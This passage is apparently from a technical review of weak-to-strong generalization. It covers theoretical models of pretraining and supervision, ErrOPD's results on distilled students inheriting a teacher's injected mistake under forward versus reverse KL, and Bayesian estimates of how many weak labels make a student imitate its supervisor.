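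The function is chosen to be hard to learn. It has no linear or quadratic trend, as in $f(z)=z^3-3z$, so a student whose direction is almost perpendicular to $v_*$ gets very little information about which way to turn. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions is typically only about half a degree from perpendicular. Adapting a 2025 theorem by Jones-McCormick and colleagues, the paper shows that if the number of labels is proportional to the dimension $d$, a student with a random start makes essentially no progress, even with true labels. The strong ceiling is then below the supervisor, whose direction is assumed to have some correlation with the truth.

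Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction $v$ in which unlabelled data vary most. The method determines this direction only up to sign, so they choose whichever of $v$ and $-v$ better fits the weak labels. This choice between two concepts takes a single bit of information. The student then refines its direction by gradient descent on the weak labels.

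If $v$ is close enough to $v_*$ and stands out enough in the data, the student starts inside a region around the truth, $w\cdot v_* \ge \tau$. In this region the average loss on the weak labels, $L_{\text{weak}}$, satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w-v_*\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\|w-v_*\|^2 - \phi\|w-v_*\|,$$

where $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss and $\phi$ limits how much the supervisor's mistakes can change the gradient. As long as the student is further than $\phi/\mu$ from the truth, training on weak labels pulls it closer on average. The main theorem states that, with a small step size and a small enough $\phi$, the student stays in the region with high probability. The bound on its expected squared distance from the truth starts at $2-2\tau$ and falls towards

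$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $\delta$ sets the step size and $G$ limits the noise in the gradients.

The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the supervisor's direction lies outside the region. A student identical to its supervisor fits the weak labels perfectly, so the gradient is zero at the supervisor's direction. If that direction lies inside the region, the inequality therefore puts its squared distance from the truth at no more than $\phi^2/\mu^2$, which is at most half the value the student's bound approaches.

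Simulations give more direct evidence. Students that started with a correlation of at least 0.7 with the truth soon outperformed their supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level over 2,000 steps. A student that started at 0.1 never outperformed it. For the functions tested, the theory guarantees a region extending only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, but in simulation the region reached about 50 degrees.

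Yao and colleagues also tested pretraining checkpoints of two language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's frozen activations to predict which reply is more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a supervisor model with about one billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the supervisor. Performance improved with later checkpoints and then levelled off.

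This is evidence that pretraining matters, but it can't separate the effect of capability from that of knowledge, since both grow during pretraining. The accuracy of a linear probe trained on true labels predicted the students' results well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is unsurprising because the students are also linear classifiers on the same activations, so the result shows little more than that students with a higher ceiling do better.

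The paper's broad claim that pretraining is necessary applies to language models and to targets too hard to learn from scratch. As the paper acknowledges, several theories predict gains without pretraining, including Moniri and Hassani's account based on regularization.

### Knowing where to look

In Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has partial knowledge of many concepts. A reward depends on $K$ tasks, each with its own direction $\theta_k$ among $d$ dimensions:

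$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(\theta_k\cdot x).$$

Pretraining gives the student a subspace $V_k$ that contains $\theta_k$ and has a much smaller dimension, $s$, but it does not give the position of $\theta_k$ within that subspace. The supervisor is a small network that has learned one task. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in that task's subspace, gets the supervisor's reward for each one, and applies a nonlinear transformation to these rewards before learning from them.

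In this theory, pretraining reduces the supervision needed by narrowing the search. The main theorem states that a constant fraction of the student's neurons for this task align with the right direction after roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples, regardless of $d$. With true labels, ordinary inputs and no transformation, the standard method needs on the order of $d^{p-1}$ examples, where $p$ is larger than 2 and grows with the difficulty of the target. At the values in the paper's simulation ($d=1{,}024$, $s=128$, $p=4$), the two expressions are about 1,400 and one billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

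Awano and Suzuki's theory does not explain how a student corrects its supervisor. Their theorem doesn't guarantee an alignment error below the largest of three quantities, two of which measure the supervisor's errors. They count the student as better because it learns the supervisor's task while still knowing tasks that the supervisor never knew. Their proof covers the directions of the neurons but not the output layer, which determines the actual rewards.

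They contrast this with standard fine-tuning on true labels, which in their setting pulls neurons for related tasks towards the new task. In the simulation, this happened before the student had learned the new task, while weak supervision left those neurons almost unchanged. The difference comes from how the inputs were chosen and the labels transformed, not from the labels being weak. A student trained on a perfect supervisor's labels for the same inputs would presumably do at least as well.

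### When distillation passes on errors

A student might hold the beginnings of its supervisor's mistake as well as the right concept. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, but in ordinary distillation, where the teacher is larger than the student, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. Its pairs included a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters teaching one with 1.7 billion, and an Olmo model with 32 billion teaching one with 7 billion.

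The task was to score eight items and return them as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to end about 20% of its lists after the seventh item, a mistake the students made in at most one of 808 samples. They then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token. The training loss was either forward or reverse KL divergence. Forward KL trains the student towards the teacher's choices, as cross-entropy on a supervisor's labels does. Reverse KL starts from the student's own choices and adjusts them according to the probability the teacher assigns them.

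After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points on average, depending on the models, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. But when a Qwen3 student already made the mistake in 0.11% of samples or more, reverse KL brought it to at least half the teacher's rate within the same 42 steps. It did not do so when the initial rate was 0.05% or less. For another model pair, the threshold was somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%.

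A simple model of a single choice explains the direction of this result. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of making the mistake, $p$ the student's, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The student's log-odds of making the mistake, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at a rate of

$$\text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p), \qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\tfrac{q}{1-q}-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.0007$, the forward rate is about 50 times the reverse rate. Reverse KL gives little weight to a choice the student almost never makes. When Li and colleagues matched reverse KL's gradient size to forward KL's at this one decision, the students learned the mistake on both model pairs tested. The formula does not predict the observed speeds, and the paper makes no claim about them.

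Reverse KL delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it, and three of eight Qwen3 runs picked it up within 210 steps. A student can also pick up a mistake while a related habit is being corrected. One student often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training with reverse KL corrected the overrun but also taught the student to stop early in 9% of samples. Training with a teacher that lacked the injected mistake corrected the overrun without causing early stopping.

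The forward results are the relevant ones for weak-to-strong training, because plain fine-tuning on weak labels uses cross-entropy. Fine-tuning students directly on the teacher's outputs, the closest match in the paper, raised the error rate by about 20 points. So a student that doesn't make a particular mistake can still learn it under the usual loss. The mistake here was very simple, a decision at a single token, and the teachers' most probable choice was still to finish the list. For Qwen3, tests that always took the student's most probable token therefore missed the inherited mistake almost entirely.

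### Students that also hold the supervisor's mistakes

Selection helps the student as long as no concept on its list matches the weak labels better than the truth does. A strong enough student should eventually have such a concept, just as future models may be able to predict human mistakes.

Treating fine-tuning as Bayesian updating shows how little a good starting point helps in this case. Suppose the student begins with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth over imitating the supervisor, and the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time. If the truth and imitation concepts each allow for their own rate of mismatches with the weak labels, each label favours imitation by $H(0.2)-H(u)$ bits on average, where $u$ is the share of weak labels that the imitation concept gets wrong and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The starting odds amount to about 20 bits,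 so about $20/(H(0.2)-H(u))$ labels are enough to cancel them.

| Weak labels that the imitation concept predicts | Labels needed to overturn the starting odds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28 |
| 90% | 79 |
| 85% | 178 |
| 80%, the same as the truth | Never |

Pretraining sets the student's starting odds of imitating its supervisor, so it delays the switch to imitation by a fixed number of labels but can't prevent it. Accounts based on the student's representational limits have the same weakness, because those limits shrink as the student becomes stronger. The expansion theory of Lang and colleagues depends on the student treating similar inputs alike, but a student that can predict exactly when its supervisor will fail may not do so.

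Being somewhat stronger than the supervisor isn't enough for a student to imitate it. A trained model is a particular combination of rules and accidents of its training data, and a student could learn all the components without learning that combination. This may be part of why the larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer mistakes. But pretraining on the supervisor's own writing, or on text from similar models, could teach the combination directly. In a small-scale version of this case, the students that *ErrOPD* started with a small error rate needed far less teaching to adopt the mistake.

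One remedy is to limit the total influence of the weak labels by giving each further label less weight. If all the labels together count as 15 full ones, a concept that imitates them perfectly gains about 11 bits, and the million-to-one odds against it fall only to about 550 to one. Early stopping has a similar effect. But the limit also makes it harder for the labels to single out the truth. Fifteen labels that are 80% accurate favour the truth over an unrelated concept by only about 4 bits, or odds of 18 to one. The remedy therefore works only if pretraining has already made the truth one of the student's few leading candidates.
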